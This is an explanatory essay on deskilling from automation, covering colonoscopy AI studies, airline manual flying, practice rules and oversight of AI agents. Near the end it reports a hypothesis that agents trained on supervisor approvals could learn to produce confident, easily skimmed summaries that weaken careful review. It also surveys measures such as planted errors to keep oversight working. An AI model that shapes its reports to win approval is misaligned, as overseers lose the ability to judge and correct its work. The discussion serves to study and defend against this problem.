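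van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may simply redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of the job. They might watch less closely for small growths but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect was genuine.

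### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the trial's percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

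| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 19 experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, 6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, 7 less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the evidence about them is weaker.

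The two studies may both be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would also fit a change of habit. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their results.

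*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one centre in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. The long period is a strength, but it also gave doctors time to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026) raised a different concern about the Japanese data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and Henry and East suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers said that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them. They thought unmeasured differences between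 the patients were a better explanation.

It is also possible that trainees who start with AI never acquire the unaided skill, though the little available evidence suggests otherwise. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, but the study included only six doctors.

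The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and then tested all of them without it, would be much more informative than another before-and-after comparison.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses the loss

Deskilling can go unnoticed because organisations usually measure the combined results of people and AI. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients when working alone and in 34% when using AI. Two years later, their unaided rate would be only 22%, but the AI has improved enough to keep the combined rate at 34%. If the clinic uses AI in every colonoscopy, its records show 34% throughout, and nobody learns of the decline until the AI fails.

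Comparing work with and without AI can make a decline in unaided skill look like a benefit of the AI. In this example, the AI's apparent benefit grows from 6 points to 12, although patients are no better off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar effect has exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. In their own data, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, and only the rate before AI was introduced showed that both figures were low. A clinic therefore needs to measure unaided performance before it installs the AI.

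It also needs a large sample. If one doctor does 100 colonoscopies without AI in each period, chance alone would typically shift the detection rate by about six points, as much as the fall in Poland. The clinic would need about 800 in each period to have a good chance of detecting a real fall of that size, so it would have to pool results from many doctors.

A well-run organisation might even let the skill lapse deliberately. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) modelled an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. While the checker works, a better one makes the staff's own skill less valuable, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustrative example, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the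 figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

These numbers come from an invented organisation, so they show how the problem can arise, not how common it is. As an emergency measure, staff could flag doubtful cases more readily during a failure. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raises the share of errors they catch from 21.5% to 50.6%. This would help only if someone had time to deal with the extra alarms.

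### Manual flying

Airline pilots have used advanced automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. In 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they seldom practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that their weaknesses were in mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

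Other studies suggest that manual skills suffer too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manually flown approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This suggests that a long career does not protect a skill that a pilot has stopped using, although the study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time.

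Pilots may not notice their own loss of skill. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic manoeuvres without automation. Performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, but the pilots believed they were still highly skilled. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much their skills had declined.

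The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when pilots suddenly have to take over from the autopilot. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings soon returned, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

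French investigators found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They may therefore never have learned the skill, rather than lost it. The distinction made little difference on the night, and automation contributed either way, because pilots seldom had to fly by hand at that height.

### Practice rules and whether they work

Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging manual flying. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to include it in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, a government auditor found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual skills, and was poorly equipped to find out how often they flew by hand.

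The binding rules cover only part of the problem. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, but a pilot could meet this rule without practising the mental tasks that Casner's pilots did badly on. Airline pilots must also pass regular proficiency checks, usually in a simulator, where instructors can safely rehearse a stall or a failed sensor.

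Rules for nuclear reactor operators require more practice. To keep an active licence in the United States, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

It is less clear how well any of this works. The link between recent practice and better flying supports regular practice, but doesn't show how much is enough or whether a rule prevents accidents. An airline can also discourage practice unintentionally. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid manual flying because they fear triggering alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. Most of the pilots and others surveyed thought that simulator training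 alone was insufficient.

Gan and Gan offer a way to calculate how much skill an organisation should hold in reserve. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and retraining takes effect only in the fourth month. Their skill declines for three months, so they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum the job requires. To use the formula, an organisation would have to measure how quickly its own staff lose skill, which few have done.

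### What other AI users could adopt

Pilots are licensed, relatively few, and regularly tested in simulators that closely reproduce their work. A regulator can ground a pilot who fails. People don't need a license to use a chatbot, and most of the tasks they use it for have no simulator or agreed standard. With hundreds of millions of users, a general rule requiring unaided practice would be impossible to enforce.

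Doctors are closer to pilots, since they have licences and, in colonoscopy, a measure of performance. van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately and schedule periods of practice with the AI off. Practising on patients without AI could harm them. A review of 20 trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is right, doctors who examined 100 patients without AI would miss every adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would otherwise have found at least one. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this harm but would not exercise the skill of moving the camera.

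A benefits office could have its caseworkers practise on old claims, just as a bank could rehearse its manual fallback on a past day's payments. This would work best if the office required the practice and set aside paid time for it, because Gillen's findings on pilots suggest that people are poor judges of whether they need practice.

Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no employer to organise this. That may not matter for most purposes, since a person who forgets how to plan a holiday itinerary can relearn it. It matters more for students, because the purpose of their tasks is to acquire the skill.

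### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

People who supervise AI agents at work may need such measures most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The supervisor tires and starts to approve requests without much thought. Because supervisors no longer do the underlying work, they also gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

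The agent could then get worse too. Developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not an observation.

They propose six groups of measures for developers and for the organisations that deploy agents:

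| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Strategic friction** | Supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's; the agent cannot take a serious step without explicit verification |
| **Decision design** | The agent asks only about decisions that need human judgement, and presents related actions together |
| **Behavioural monitoring** | Planted errors show whether supervisors are still checking; software notes when reviews get shorter but approvals stay constant |
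| **Training and exercises** | Supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| **Workload and scheduling** | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI |
| **Role design** | Supervisors have the right expertise, do not gain from approving the output, and have no targets that punish careful review |

Only a few of these measures, mainly the exercises and the rotation, directly maintain unaided skill, while most of the others protect attention. A software company that planted errors in an agent's code could learn that its reviewers were missing them, but not whether the reviewers were tired or no longer understood the code. Retesting the reviewers after a day's rest would help to separate the two causes.

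Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other uses of AI, and nobody has yet tested the full set of measures together.

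### Skills that people can give up

Many skills have disappeared without much harm. The philosopher Appiah gives the examples of sailors, who lost the skill of using a sextant when satellite navigation arrived, and drivers, who no longer need to know how to repair an engine. In such cases individuals became less skilled, but overall performance improved.

The US Navy's experience complicates the example of the sailors. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the Navy ended all training in celestial navigation in 2006 but restored it for ships' navigators in 2011. It brought the subject back to the Naval Academy in 2015 because cyberattacks had become a greater threat to electronic navigation and ships had no other backup. A recreational sailor near the coast could still reasonably manage without a sextant, but a warship may have to operate while an enemy is trying to disable its electronics.

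*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills" but can safely leave other tasks, such as vacuuming a floor, to machines. For work where safety matters, a more practical test is how soon someone would need the skill after the machine failed. The Navy had years to rebuild its training, but the crew of Flight 447 had only minutes to respond, so their skills had to be ready in advance.

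Doctors may need to keep more of their unaided skill in colonoscopy than that test suggests, because they need their own judgement even while the AI is working. Another letter about the Polish study warns that doctors who wait for the AI's markings may miss growths that it does not detect. A clinic can usually postpone an examination if its AI breaks down, but it would have no reason to do so in these cases because the AI would appear to be working normally.
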